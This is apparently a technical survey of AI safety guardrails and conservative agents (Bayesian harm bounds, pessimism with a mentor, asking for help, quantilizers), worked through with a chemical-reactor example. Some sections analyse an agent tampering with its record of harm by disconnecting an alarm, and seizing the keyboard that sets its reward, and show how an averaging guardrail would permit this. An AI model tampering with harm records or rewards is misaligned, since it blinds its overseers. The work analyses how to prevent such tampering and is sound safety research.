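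where the maximum is over all theories (Proposition 4.3). It follows from Proposition 4.2, because the true theory is one of those compared and its posterior is at least δ × its prior. For the hot batch the highest product is 0.0060, so with a prior of 0.01 and δ = 0.05 the bound is 0.0060/0.0005 = 12. Since no probability exceeds 1, this tells the controller nothing. The bound would fall below a harm cap of 0.01 only if every product were below 0.000005.

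### The hot batch under each rule

In the reactor example, the posteriors are 0.90 for a sound vessel, 0.09 for worn seals and 0.01 for a cracked wall. The plausible set includes worn seals when α is at most 0.09/0.99, or about 0.091, and the cracked wall when α is at most 0.01.

| Rule | Theories behind the estimate | Estimated harm | Decision with C = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | All three, weighted | 0.0087 | Allow |
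| Plausible set, α = 0.2 | Sound vessel | 0.001 | Allow |
| Plausible set, α = 0.05 | Sound vessel, worn seals | 0.02 | Block |
| Plausible set, α = 0.005 | All three | 0.60 | Block |
| Highest product | Cracked wall | 0.60 | Block |

With α = 0.2, the highest forecast in the plausible set is lower than the posterior average, because the set drops the two worrying theories. Taking the highest forecast is therefore cautious only if α is small enough. With α = 0.05, the guardrail makes the right decision for a cracked vessel by luck, because it has dropped the crack theory and blocks the batch only because the forecast for worn seals also exceeds the cap, C. If C were 0.05, it would allow the batch.

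The stricter rules would also block the hot batch if the vessel were sound and the true risk were 0.001. The controller assigns that case a probability of 0.9.

### Choosing alpha without knowing the prior of the truth

The true theory stays in the plausible set with probability at least 1 − α/(its prior). If the three theories about the vessel had equal priors before the inspection, this lower bound is 40 percent for α = 0.2, 85 percent for α = 0.05 and 98.5 percent for α = 0.005. If the cracked-wall theory had a prior of 0.01 and the wall is cracked, even α = 0.005 guarantees only a 50 percent chance that the theory stays in the set. Whoever sets α therefore has to guess how low the true theory's prior might be. If that prior is half what they guessed, the upper bound on the chance of excluding the true theory doubles.

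*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum post, accepts the theorems but objects that people can't know the true theory has a positive prior unless they know that the system's picture of the world is adequate. The guarantee was supposed to spare them from having to establish that. The objection is strongest when the true theory has zero prior weight, because the bound then gives no protection. If the true theory merely has a low prior, the bound still holds for a small enough α, but the system has to consult more theories. Bengio and colleagues hope for bounds that work with partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong. Such bounds might remove the need for a single theory that gets everything right.

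The post also notes the assumption that the theories can be listed. If they differ in a continuous quantity, such as the width of the crack, each exact width normally has a prior of zero, so no α is small enough. The controller could round widths to the nearest tenth of a millimetre, but then none of the listed theories may be exactly true.

Statisticians have a way to build the set without guessing the true theory's prior. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) uses the ratio of a theory's prior to its posterior. For the true theory, this ratio starts at 1 and is a supermartingale. A theory stays in the set as long as its ratio is below 1/δ, which means its posterior is above δ times its prior. The true theory then stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ, however low its prior.

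*Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes* (2020) applies the same ratio to unknown functions, which are too numerous to list. In this setting, a worse prior makes the set larger, but the set remains valid. A small change to the prior changes the set only slightly if it has little effect on the weight of the true function.

For the hot batch, with equal priors and δ = 0.05, this version drops the cracked-wall theory, because its posterior of 0.01 is below 0.05 × 1/3. With δ = 0.02, it keeps the theory. A guardrail that used the ratio would have a different problem, because a far-fetched theory with a prior of one in a billion could block actions until the data counted against it. A cut-off at α removes such a theory from the start.

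### What the probability delta applies to

The failure probability δ applies once to the agent's whole lifetime, while the harm cap applies to each action. If the caps on separate actions add up to ε, the total chance of harm under the true theory is at most δ + ε. For 25 hot batches with a cap of 0.002 each and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.10. Lowering the caps can't bring the bound below δ, so an agent that must keep its lifetime risk under 1 percent also needs δ below 0.01, which requires a smaller α.

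An action the guardrail allows can have a probability of harm greater than δ, because δ limits only how often the guardrail drops the true theory from the plausible set. Imagine 1,000 plants with cracked vessels, each with a guardrail set to C = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. On average, at most 50 of the guardrails will ever drop the crack from the plausible set, and the others never allow a hot batch. Any hot batch that runs is therefore at a plant where the guardrail has failed, and its chance of rupturing the vessel is 0.60.

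*When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?* (2026) draws the same distinction for a similar rule. An agent keeps a set of causal graphs, each a hypothesis about which variables affect which, and acts only if the action would be beneficial under every graph in the set. The resulting bound applies to the probability that the agent acts and does harm, not to the probability of harm given that it has acted. The first probability can be small simply because the agent seldom acts.

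### An experiment with exploding arms

Bengio and colleagues compared the rules in a bandit problem with ten options and explosive rewards. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options ("arms") with unknown rewards. Here, the agent knew which of ten features each arm had. A hidden vector of ten zeros and ones marked which features counted toward the reward. An arm's mean reward was the number of its features marked with a one, and the actual reward varied around this mean with a variance of 1. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible vectors was a theory, and the agent gave them equal priors.

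The agent favoured arms with a high expected reward but chose partly at random. An episode ended after 25 steps, or earlier if the guardrail rejected every arm or a reward above the threshold caused an explosion. The agent was therefore seeking the same high rewards that created the danger, which was meant to imitate a conflict between profit and safety. Each guardrail ran for 10,000 episodes at several harm caps. The comparison included the highest-product rule, the plausible set, the posterior average and a "cheating" guardrail that used the true probability of harm.

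| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Near zero for small C, high for C = 0.1 | Generally above that of the posterior average |
| Posterior average | Zero for small C, frequent for larger C | Generally below that of the cheating guardrail |
| Plausible set, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher, until early deaths reduce it at C = 0.1 |
| Plausible set, α near 0 | Few | Low |
| Highest product | Similar to α near 0 | Similar to α near 0 |

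For intermediate values of α, the plausible set performed much like the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The highest-product rule had no guarantee in this setting, because the agent's choices meant the data were not independent, and some vectors could give identical predictions.

With 1,024 equally probable vectors, each has a prior probability of about 0.00098. The probability that the estimate is high enough is at least 1 − 1,024α, a bound that is positive only if α is below about 0.00098. The bound is about 49 percent when α = 0.0005, and raising it to 95 percent requires α to be below about 0.00005.

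At the start of an episode, any α below 0.00098 puts all 1,024 vectors in the plausible set. The guardrail then evaluates each arm using the vector under which all the arm's features add to the reward. An arm with five features has a mean reward of 5 under that vector, compared with 2.5 on average over all the vectors. Low α led the guardrail to reject almost every action, even at the larger harm caps. If it rejects all ten arms at the first step, the episode ends before the agent has learned anything that could lower the estimate.

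In a separate test without guardrails or deaths, Bengio and colleagues let an agent choose arms uniformly at random and compared the estimates with the true probabilities of harm. For larger α, the estimates were high enough much more often than the theorem guarantees, but this was because of the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. A guardrail can therefore be accurate overall and still make errors on the actions that most need blocking.

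The results also depend on how the explosion threshold is set. In the first version of the paper, Bengio and colleagues set it in each episode to the best arm's mean reward, so no arm had more than a 0.5 probability of exploding on a given step. At the larger caps, the posterior average led to only slightly more deaths than the cheating guardrail. In the final version, they set the threshold to an estimate of the best arm's mean reward averaged over many episodes. The best arm's mean reward in a given episode could then be well above the threshold, and the posterior average led to frequent deaths at the larger caps.

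Both versions also favour the posterior average because the experimenters drew the hidden vector from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior. This guaranteed that the agent's probabilities were calibrated. Averaging is most dangerous when the prior gives the true theory much too little weight, because the other theories can then outweigh it, and that never happened here. The experiment shows how much reward the agent loses by using the plausible set, but not how much the set would help an agent with a bad prior.

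### Tampering with the record of harm

An agent learns about harm from some record, such as an alarm log or people's reports, so it could satisfy its guardrail by interfering with the record. Bengio and colleagues analyze this with two theories that are identical except in what they count as harm. Under the true "occurrence" theory, H = 1 when harm has occurred, while under the "record" theory, H = 1 when the record shows that it has.

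As long as the recording works, both theories give every observation the same probability, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to that of their priors. More data can't distinguish them, even if people label every incident correctly. If the recording fails, the data favor the record theory. Suppose the vessel ruptures after someone has disconnected the alarm. The log shows no rupture, as the record theory predicts and the occurrence theory doesn't, so the true theory loses credence even though a rupture has occurred.

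But the true theory can be useful even if it isn't the most probable one. For small α, the plausible set probably contains both theories at every time before the first failure, with a probability that approaches 1 as α approaches zero. If the occurrence theory also counts tampering with the record as harm, the guardrail can block the first tampering attempt, no matter when it happens.

Suppose the agent proposes to disconnect the alarm, and its credence is 0.005 in the occurrence theory and 0.995 in the record theory. The probability of harm is 1 under the occurrence theory and 0 under the record theory. The posterior average probability of harm is therefore 0.005, and a cap of 0.01 allows the action. With α = 0.001, the plausible set contains both theories. The highest probability of harm among them is 1, so the same cap blocks the action.

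The argument works only if someone has built a system that includes the occurrence theory and can compute the probability of harm under it. One of Bengio's co-authors, introducing the paper on the Alignment Forum, anticipated the objection that obtaining such a system is the hard part, and agreed. Obtaining one may require solving "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows about a situation when the available measurements may be misleading. The co-author described the aim as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety. The theorems assume exact posteriors, and approximating the plausible set with a neural network is harder than approximating the posterior alone.

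### Alarming theories that the data cannot remove

The bound guarantees that the estimate is rarely too low, but it doesn't limit how far the estimate can be above the true value. Bengio and colleagues list this first among their open problems. They note that some simple theories may fit even an arbitrarily large dataset and still predict harm from harmless actions.

For the reactor, one such theory is that the vessel is sound at every temperature tried so far and will rupture at any higher one. This theory and the theory that the vessel is sound at all the temperatures in question predict the existing records equally well, so their posteriors keep the same ratio as their priors. If the priors are 0.001 and 0.10, that ratio is 1 to 100, and the rupture theory has a posterior of about 0.01 once the data have eliminated the other theories. With α = 0.0005 it stays in the plausible set, and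 the guardrail blocks every hotter batch. Only a hotter batch could refute it, so no amount of data at the present temperature would change the decision.

Raising α above 0.01 would exclude the alarming theory, but it would also remove the guarantee for any true theory with a prior of 0.01 or less, which might include the theory that the wall is cracked. People can't use the posteriors to decide which of two equally improbable warnings to take seriously. Defining the harm event H more narrowly might help. If H is a rupture, a theory that predicts only minor leaks at higher temperatures needn't block a batch, but this doesn't help with theories that predict a rupture.

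Evidence could come from someone other than the agent. If an experienced operator runs a hotter batch and the vessel holds, the alarming theory loses credence without the guardrail having allowed the agent to run one. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor of this kind, who demonstrates behaviour that is not harmful, could plausibly limit excessive caution, but they do not prove a bound for it.

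## Planning for the worst case and asking a mentor

A guardrail checks one proposed action at a time, and people must define the harm event before using it. In a complex environment, nobody can list every bad outcome in advance. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, therefore build caution into the agent's own planning. Their agent plans for the worst case among its leading theories and can hand any choice to a mentor, which may be a person or a policy that people already trust. They prove that if the agent is pessimistic enough, it will probably never cause an unprecedented event, even one that nobody has described to it.

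### How the pessimistic agent chooses

The agent has a list of theories, each of which predicts the next observation and reward from the whole history so far. The list can be infinite, and the theories can include traps from which there is no return. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy π under a theory τ is the expected reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step:

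V(π, τ) = (1 − γ) × E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …].

The factor 1 − γ keeps the value between 0 and 1. The agent ranks its theories by posterior and takes them from the top until their combined posterior exceeds the pessimism level, β. It then chooses the policy with the highest minimum value over those theories:

maximise over π: min over the top theories of V(π, τ).

The minimum applies only to the choice of theory. Within each theory, the agent still averages over good and bad luck.

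Suppose the reactor controller compares a policy of running every future batch hot with one of keeping the present temperature. A hot batch earns a reward of 1 and an ordinary batch earns 0.7. A rupture ends almost all reward, and γ is 0.9. With the rupture probabilities used so far, the hot policy is worth about 0.99 if the vessel is sound, 0.83 if the seals are worn and 0.06 if the wall is cracked. The ordinary policy is worth 0.70 in every case.

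| Pessimism level | Theories consulted | Worst case, hot | Worst case, ordinary | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.85 | Sound vessel | 0.99 | 0.70 | Hot |
| β = 0.95 | Sound vessel, worn seals | 0.83 | 0.70 | Hot |
| β = 0.995 | All three | 0.06 | 0.70 | Ordinary |

An agent that maximized the posterior average would run hot batches, which average about 0.97. The cracked-wall theory has a posterior of only 0.01, so it affects the decision only if β is at least 0.99. In general, a theory with posterior p is always consulted if β is above 1 − p.

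### When the agent asks the mentor

An agent with β = 0.995 would keep the current temperature indefinitely unless the mentor provided evidence about higher temperatures. The agent has credences about both the mentor's policy and the world, and updates them whenever the mentor chooses an action.

At each step, the agent draws one theory of the world and one model of the mentor at random, each with a probability equal to its posterior. This method is known as Thompson sampling. The agent then works out X, the value of that mentor's policy in that world, and compares it with Y, the best worst-case value it can achieve by itself. It asks the mentor if

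X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0,

where Z is a random positive number that is sometimes very small and sometimes above 1.

Suppose Z is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, and Y is 0.70. If the agent draws the sound vessel and a mentor who runs hot batches, X is 0.99, which is 0.29 above Y, so the agent asks with probability 0.29/2, or about 15 percent. If it draws the cracked wall and the same mentor, X is 0.06, which is below Y, so it doesn't ask. The agent lets the mentor choose more often when the mentor might gain more over the cautious plan.

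### Why a pessimist respects precedent

Let E be some event that has never happened, such as running a batch above 300 degrees. Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem concerns a theory that matches the true theory exactly until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No data collected at the present temperature can refute theories of this type, which made the guardrail in the previous section overcautious but makes the agent here safe.

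The true theory has prior w, and the copy has prior c × w. As long as E has not happened, both theories give every observation the same probability, so the copy's posterior is c times the true theory's. The supermartingale inequality from the previous section implies that the true theory's posterior stays above δ × w forever with probability at least 1 − δ. In that case, the copy's posterior stays above δ × c × w.

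Now choose δ so that δ × c × w = 1 − β. The theories that the agent leaves out have a combined posterior below 1 − β, so the copy can't be one of them. Under the copy, any policy that begins by causing E has a value of zero, and its worst-case value is therefore zero too. If some other policy has a positive worst-case value, the agent prefers it. If none does, Y is 0 and the agent asks the mentor. It follows that

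P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/(c × w).

Cohen and Hutter call this the "Probably Respecting Precedent" theorem and write c as c_E because it depends on the event. If c_E = 0.001, w = 0.01 and β = 1 − 10⁻⁷, the bound is 1 − 10⁻⁷/10⁻⁵ = 0.99. With β = 1 − 10⁻⁶ it falls to 0.90, and with β = 1 − 10⁻⁵ it is zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

The bound applies to the actual probability, under the true theory, over the agent's whole lifetime. It holds only if the true theory and the copy both have positive priors. To include the copy, Cohen and Hutter let the list contain every theory that a program can compute within some limit on time and memory. Checking whether E has happened adds little computation, so the copy is on the list if the true theory is and the added check fits within the limit. The agent's designers never have to specify what E is.

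The drawback is that a guardrail needs α below 0.01 × w, or 10⁻⁴ in this example, to keep the true theory in the plausible set with a probability of 0.99. The pessimistic agent needs 1 − β to be a thousand times smaller, because the copy starts with a thousandth of the true theory's prior. One remedy is to have the mentor choose the first N actions. The true theory's posterior then serves as the new prior. If it rises from 0.01 to 0.5 during that time, the bound for the same β improves from 0.99 to 0.9998.

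### Which events the theorem covers

In the theorem, an event is a set of histories that each end with an action, so E happens at the moment someone acts. "The vessel ruptures" is a poor choice of E because the rupture is a chance result of the action and enters the history only afterwards. At the next step, E happens whatever anyone does, so the agent finds that every policy has a worst-case value of zero and asks the mentor. This satisfies the theorem even though the vessel has already ruptured.

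A better choice is "someone takes an action that has more than a 1 percent chance of rupturing the vessel under the true theory". Nobody needs to know which actions these are, as long as a program could identify them within the limits. With the numbers above, the probability is at least 99 percent that the agent never takes such an action unless the mentor has already taken one. Smaller risks can still add up over many batches.

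The theorem also applies equally to good and bad unprecedented events, such as curing a disease for the first time and causing an epidemic. The bound depends on the prior of the copy. If the prior favours simple theories, an event that takes a long description has a low c_E, and for a given β the bound becomes useless once c_E is small enough. With w = 0.01 and β = 1 − 10⁻⁷, this happens at c_E = 10⁻⁵. Lowering β to permit a complicated but useful innovation removes the guarantee for equally complicated disasters. Raising β adds alarming theories to the calculation, and Cohen and Hutter mention that Gaskett (2003) found extreme pessimism more harmful than helpful in practice.

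Once the mentor has caused E, the protection for that event ends. If an operator runs one batch above 300 degrees in an emergency and some reward follows, that reward refutes the copy, and the agent may then run hot batches when there is no emergency. "A batch above 300 degrees without an emergency" is still unprecedented, but it is a different event with its own, probably lower, c_E.

Cohen and Hutter draw a corollary by letting E be "an action that the mentor would never take". The mentor can't cause this event, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to cause it. The probability that the agent ever takes such an action therefore approaches zero as β approaches 1.

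Cohen and Hutter also suggest, informally, that pessimism would discourage an agent from tampering with its rewards, much as a small α can block tampering with the record of harm. For example, one theory might equate reward with a number that someone types at a keyboard, and another with how satisfied the operators are. Seizing the keyboard presumably has a low value under the second theory, and a pessimistic agent that considers both theories would use that lower value. Cohen and Hutter do not claim to have settled the matter.

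### Matching the mentor and sometimes doing better

Cohen and Hutter also prove that, with probability 1, the value of their agent's policy eventually matches or exceeds the value of the mentor's, to within any margin above zero, and the probability that the agent asks the mentor at a given step tends to zero.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the mentor's policy were better than the agent's by at least some fixed amount infinitely often. On those occasions, the agent would keep asking with a probability that doesn't shrink to zero. Each time the mentor acted, the agent would observe the results, and the predictions of its leading theories about the mentor's policy would approach those of the true theory. The worst-case value of copying the mentor would therefore approach its true value. Since the agent always picks the policy with the best worst-case value, its policy could no longer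 be worse than the mentor's by that fixed amount.

The agent can also surpass the mentor. In one example, heads earns a reward of 1, tails earns 1/2, and the mentor flips a fair coin, for an average of 3/4. A sequence that starts with tails and then alternates has a discounted value of

1/2 + (1/2) × γ/(1 + γ),

which is 0.737 for γ = 0.9. That is below 3/4, so an agent that matches the mentor's value has to choose heads more than half of the time in the long run. Anyone who counted the flips would eventually be able to tell the agent from the mentor, however high β is. Pessimism therefore doesn't turn the agent into an imitator, though the theorem in this example shows only that heads comes up more than half of the time, not that the agent settles on heads.

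Both performance results concern the limit of infinite time. They don't give the reward after a thousand batches or the number of queries. For example, if the agent asked with probability 1/t at step t, that probability would tend to zero, but the expected number of queries would grow without limit. Cohen and Hutter knew of no finite-time performance bound for agents in general environments, and traps rule out the usual regret bounds.

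The agent is also impractical to run. It has to compute posteriors over an enormous list of theories and then search every sequence of actions and observations up to some horizon, which is feasible only for very simple lists. Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an ideal that practical systems might approximate.

The theorem does not rule out the mentor causing E, so it protects against a catastrophe only if the mentor avoids causing one. Cohen and Hutter have the mentor choose actions rather than approve the agent's. A reactor operator, for example, may avoid dangerous procedures by sticking to what he knows, but fail to see the danger in a clever procedure that a machine proposes.

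### Why asking rarely is dangerous in general

Plaut and colleagues avoid credences about the world altogether. They use the product of per-step chances of avoiding catastrophe from the first section, and they measure the agent's regret against the mentor:

regret = mentor's product − agent's product.

Both products use the same sequence of inputs. Regret should approach zero as the number of steps T grows, and the agent should ask the mentor on a shrinking share of steps, although it learns only by asking.

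To learn anything about a situation in which it hasn't asked, the agent needs some link between situations. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*. If m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, and p(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe with action a, then

|p(x, m(x)) − p(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′.

Copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as asking again, and L measures how fast this safety decreases as the distance between the two situations grows.

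Even so, an agent that asks the mentor on a vanishing share of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid. The proof divides the inputs, which are numbers between 0 and 1, into f equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is always safe. The other is safe at the edges, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe dips to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle. Since the two actions are equally safe at the edges, knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help the agent identify the safe action in the next.

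With a million steps, 1,000 queries, 10,000 sections and L = 1, at least 9,000 sections never receive a query. The agent can only guess there, so it is wrong about half the time. A wrong action carries an average risk of 0.000025. Across 450,000 wrong actions the risks add up to 11.25, so the chance of survival is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

The construction works if there are many more sections than queries and many fewer sections than steps. Such a number exists whenever the number of queries grows more slowly than T. A million sections would be too many, because a mistake would carry a risk of at most 0.0000005, and even an agent that was wrong every time would survive with a probability of about 0.61. Knowing L and all of the inputs in advance doesn't help the agent.

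### Why a learnable mentor changes the answer

In that construction, the mentor's choices follow no pattern from one section to the next. Real mentors usually follow rules that an observer can learn. For example, an operator might run hot batches whenever the pressure is below some threshold, and an observer could estimate that threshold fairly well from a few observations on either side of it.

Learning theory measures how hard a class of policies is to learn by its *dimension*. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis, or VC, dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class contains a policy for every possible pattern of choices, and it is 1 for the threshold rule. If a class has Littlestone dimension d, a learner who always hears the right answer afterwards can make at most d mistakes, even if an adversary picks the inputs. The threshold rule has infinite Littlestone dimension, because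 an adversary can keep choosing pressures ever closer to the threshold. It becomes learnable if the inputs are "smooth", meaning the adversary can't concentrate them too heavily in any small region.

Plaut and colleagues prove that their algorithm's regret and the rate at which it asks the mentor for help both tend to zero if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite Littlestone dimension. The same holds if the class has finite VC dimension and the inputs are smooth.

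1. It gives every candidate policy a weight and proposes the action of a policy drawn at random in proportion to the weights.
2. With a small fixed probability it asks the mentor anyway, and lowers the weight of the policies that disagree with the answer.
3. Otherwise it looks for the most similar earlier input at which it asked because the situation was unfamiliar and the mentor chose the proposed action. If that input is too far away, it asks again. If not, it takes the proposed action.

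The weights limit how often the agent departs from the mentor, and the distance check limits the extra risk of each departure, which local generalization caps at L times the distance. Both are needed because many small risks can add up, as they do in the impossibility proof, and a single action in a completely unfamiliar situation may be fatal. If the agent tightens the distance threshold at the right rate as T grows, the number of mistakes multiplied by the risk of each tends to zero.

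The algorithm doesn't use L or the chances of catastrophe, so the result holds simultaneously for every harm that satisfies local generalization. Some assumption like this is necessary. If any departure from the mentor could be fatal, the agent would have to avoid all mistakes, which Plaut and colleagues show is impossible even with smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension.

The bound compares the agent with the mentor, so it offers little assurance of safety if the mentor is reckless. If the mentor's chance of survival tends to zero, the agent can have no regret even though its own chance also tends to zero. The paper suggests that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if no mentor is almost always safe in it.

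### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

The 2024 result does not establish whether the agent achieves anything besides survival. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends that result to environments where actions change the agent's later situation, sometimes permanently. The mentor and the agent start from the same state and then follow separate paths. If the agent falls into a trap that the mentor avoids, it loses reward relative to the mentor at every later step.

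The paper splits the lost reward into a part from taking worse actions in the states the agent reaches and a part from reaching worse states. The proof measures the second part by the reward the mentor would have received in those states. Local generalization now also applies to what happens next, so copying the mentor from a similar state only slightly changes the probabilities of the next state. Let R be the bound on the total extra risk the agent takes over its lifetime. At any step, the agent's distribution over states then differs from the mentor's by at most about R, which reduces reward by at most R per step. Over T steps, the total loss is at most (T + 1) × R. Since R tends to zero, the average loss per step does too.

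This step of the proof needs no new algorithm, because any method that reliably avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense, whatever the catastrophe is, also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. This doesn't imply that avoiding only one particular catastrophe, such as a rupture, is enough to earn a high reward.

Both papers give rates that depend heavily on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The table shows these rates for a million steps, omitting constants and logarithms.

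| Dimensions | Regret, 2024 | Share of steps with a query, 2024 | Extra risk and share of queries, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% | 0.03 (3%) |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% | 0.10 (10%) |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% | 0.53 (53%) |

With ten dimensions, the 2025 rate would reach 1 percent only after about 10⁴⁴ steps, because the agent has to ask in every region of the space of situations and the number of regions grows exponentially with n. The paper suggests that an initial set of recorded mentor decisions could considerably reduce the burden of asking. It also says the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The agent needs a perfect measure of distance between situations, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar ones. It must also observe the full state and know which class the mentor's policy belongs to.

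### Learning from an adviser who is safe but seldom right

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, shows that an agent can learn near-optimal behaviour with help from a mentor who avoids disasters but isn't good at the task. The mentor must never take an action that destroys long-term value and, in every state, must take a best long-term action with a probability above some ε, so the mentor could be right only 5 percent of the time, for example.

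Kosoy's agent starts with equal credence in N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the adviser. At regular intervals, the agent draws a hypothesis from its posterior and follows the best policy under that hypothesis. It takes an action only if the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers. Otherwise, it lets the adviser choose.

The check works because one of the hypotheses is true. If the adviser might take the action under every hypothesis, then the real adviser, who never enters traps, might take it. The agent can therefore act without knowing why the action is safe.

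To keep the list manageable, the agent discards any hypothesis whose posterior falls below a threshold η. Since the true hypothesis has prior 1/N, the supermartingale inequality implies that the agent discards it with probability at most ηN. A higher threshold saves queries by discarding false hypotheses sooner, but it also raises the risk of discarding the true one.

Kosoy's results are for a discounted future with an effective length of 1/(1 − γ) steps. With suitable settings, the normalized regret is at most proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of queries grows roughly like (1 − γ)^(−1/4). For an effective length of 100 million steps, these expressions are 0.01 and 100. The regret bound also includes a factor of N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. For a hundred hypotheses, this factor is 1,000, which raises the 0.01 to 10. Normalized regret can't exceed 1, so the bound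 would be uninformative without a far longer horizon.

An agent that always deferred to its adviser might never improve, because an adviser who acts at random meets the requirements if every action is safe. The guarantee covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and people have to choose the horizon before the agent starts.

### What each method has to assume

| Method | Needed in advance | Needed from the mentor | Performance |
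|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | A list of theories that includes the true one and its copies | Doesn't cause the catastrophe | At least the mentor's, in the limit |
| Kosoy | A finite list that includes the true environment and adviser | Never enters traps and is sometimes right | Near-optimal over long horizons |
| Plaut and colleagues | The class of the mentor's policy and a measure of distance | Almost always safe, with a fixed and learnable policy | Survival close to the mentor's |
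| *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* | The same | Safe and competent, with a fixed and learnable policy | Reward close to the mentor's |

All four assume that the truth is on some list. Cohen and Hutter's list has to include the real world. Their safety proof doesn't use the agent's models of the mentor, so the mentor can be unpredictable as long as he is safe. Plaut and colleagues need no theory of what makes vessels rupture, but they assume that the mentor's policy belongs to the known class. An operator who decides differently when he is tired would violate this assumption unless his tiredness is part of the recorded situation.

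An assumption about the mentor is easier to test than one about the world, because people can check a class of policies against thousands of the operator's past decisions. They can't check whether a list of theories contains the one that correctly predicts an accident nobody has seen. The measure of distance is harder to test, because its errors matter most in situations missing from the records. If a batch with a contaminated ingredient looks ordinary to the agent's sensors, the agent will treat it as familiar and won't ask the mentor.

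None of the methods protects against a danger the mentor is unaware of. If the operator runs hot batches because he doesn't know the wall is cracked, an agent that learns from him may run them too.

### When no mentor is available

Providing a mentor for every deployed system may be impractical, and help may arrive too late. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can't ask anyone for help but can abstain. At each step, the agent sees an input and either does nothing or follows an existing policy. Doing nothing gives a reward of 0, while following the policy gives a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy is known to be beneficial in one familiar situation. Its expected reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, so the possible loss grows with distance from that situation.

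Liaw and Plaut first show that trying the policy once, regardless of the input, can be ruinous. If the reward is 1 − L × distance, and very distant inputs are common enough to make the average distance infinite, a single attempt has an infinite expected loss.

Caution doesn't help if every situation is unfamiliar. Suppose L = 1 and every input lies at a distance of 1,000 over 1,000 steps. The policy may earn 1 every time or lose 999 every time, and the algorithm can find out which only by trying it. One attempt loses 999 in the bad case, while never trying forgoes 1,000 in the good case. No algorithm can make the average regret approach zero as such problems grow.

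Liaw and Plaut's algorithm achieves vanishing average regret when the inputs come independently from one fixed distribution. It follows the policy only within a trusted region around the familiar situation, and stops following it where observations show that the policy is harmful. The region is larger for longer horizons because a longer run can absorb larger losses. The regret bound worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions, as it does for the methods that use a mentor.

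Without a mentor, the agent learns about harm by suffering some of it. This suits harms that grow gradually as the agent moves away from familiar situations, because it can learn from a small loss that a larger one may follow. A pressure vessel that works normally up to a certain pressure and bursts just above it would satisfy the assumption only with a very large L, and the agent might get no warning before the rupture.

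## Staying close to a trusted policy

An agent can't learn in advance from a pressure vessel that bursts without warning, but the operators' records may show that their usual choices rarely cause a rupture. If the agent's choices stay statistically close to theirs, its rupture rate can't be much higher. This approach doesn't require estimating the risk of each action or even listing the possible harms.

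Jessica Taylor proposed a rule of this kind in *Quantilizers* (2016), which her employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarized in *New paper* (2015). The rule starts from a base distribution γ, which might give each action the probability that a human operator would choose it. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top actions that together make up a fraction q of the probability in γ, and picks one of them at random in proportion to γ. With q = 0.01, it picks from the top 1 percent of what an operator might do.

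### Why harm is at most 1/q times the base rate

A quantilizer takes an action in the top fraction with probability γ(a)/q and never takes the others. (An action on the boundary gets whatever probability is left.) No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base. If h(a) is the true probability of harm from action a, and P(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes it, then

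Σ P(a) × h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × h(a).

The sum on the right is the base rate of harm. With a base rate of 10⁻⁶ and q = 0.01, the bound is 10⁻⁴. The agent doesn't need to know h, and the inequality holds for every nonnegative cost, including harms that nobody has thought of.

Harm reaches the bound if all the dangerous actions are in the top 1 percent. This can easily happen when the utility function omits something. For example, if it counts only yield, and heat raises both yield and the risk of a rupture, the most dangerous batches will rank highest.

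No other rule with this guarantee has a higher expected utility. If a rule took some action more than 1/q times as often as the base does, a harm caused only by that action would break the guarantee. Every rule with the guarantee must therefore obey the same cap on each action, and it maximizes expected utility by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the cap allows.

The cap also applies to delegating the decision to another agent. An agent that only has to reach a "good enough" result might do so by building a second agent that maximizes utility without restraint. If operators would build such an agent with probability 10⁻⁹, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 builds one with probability at most 10⁻⁷.

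Because the bound ignores benefits, it guarantees little when ordinary actions have large side effects in both directions. Suppose half of them do unnoticed good worth 1,000 and the other half do unnoticed damage of 1,000. The base's average effect is zero, but its expected damage, ignoring the good, is 500. For q = 0.01 the bound is 50,000, although the worst possible action does only 1,000 in damage. MIRI lists such cases among the known weaknesses.

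### What a smaller q gains

Suppose the yields of the operators' usual recipes follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the agent predicts yields correctly.

| q | Average yield | Bound on harm per action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 100 | 10⁻⁶ |
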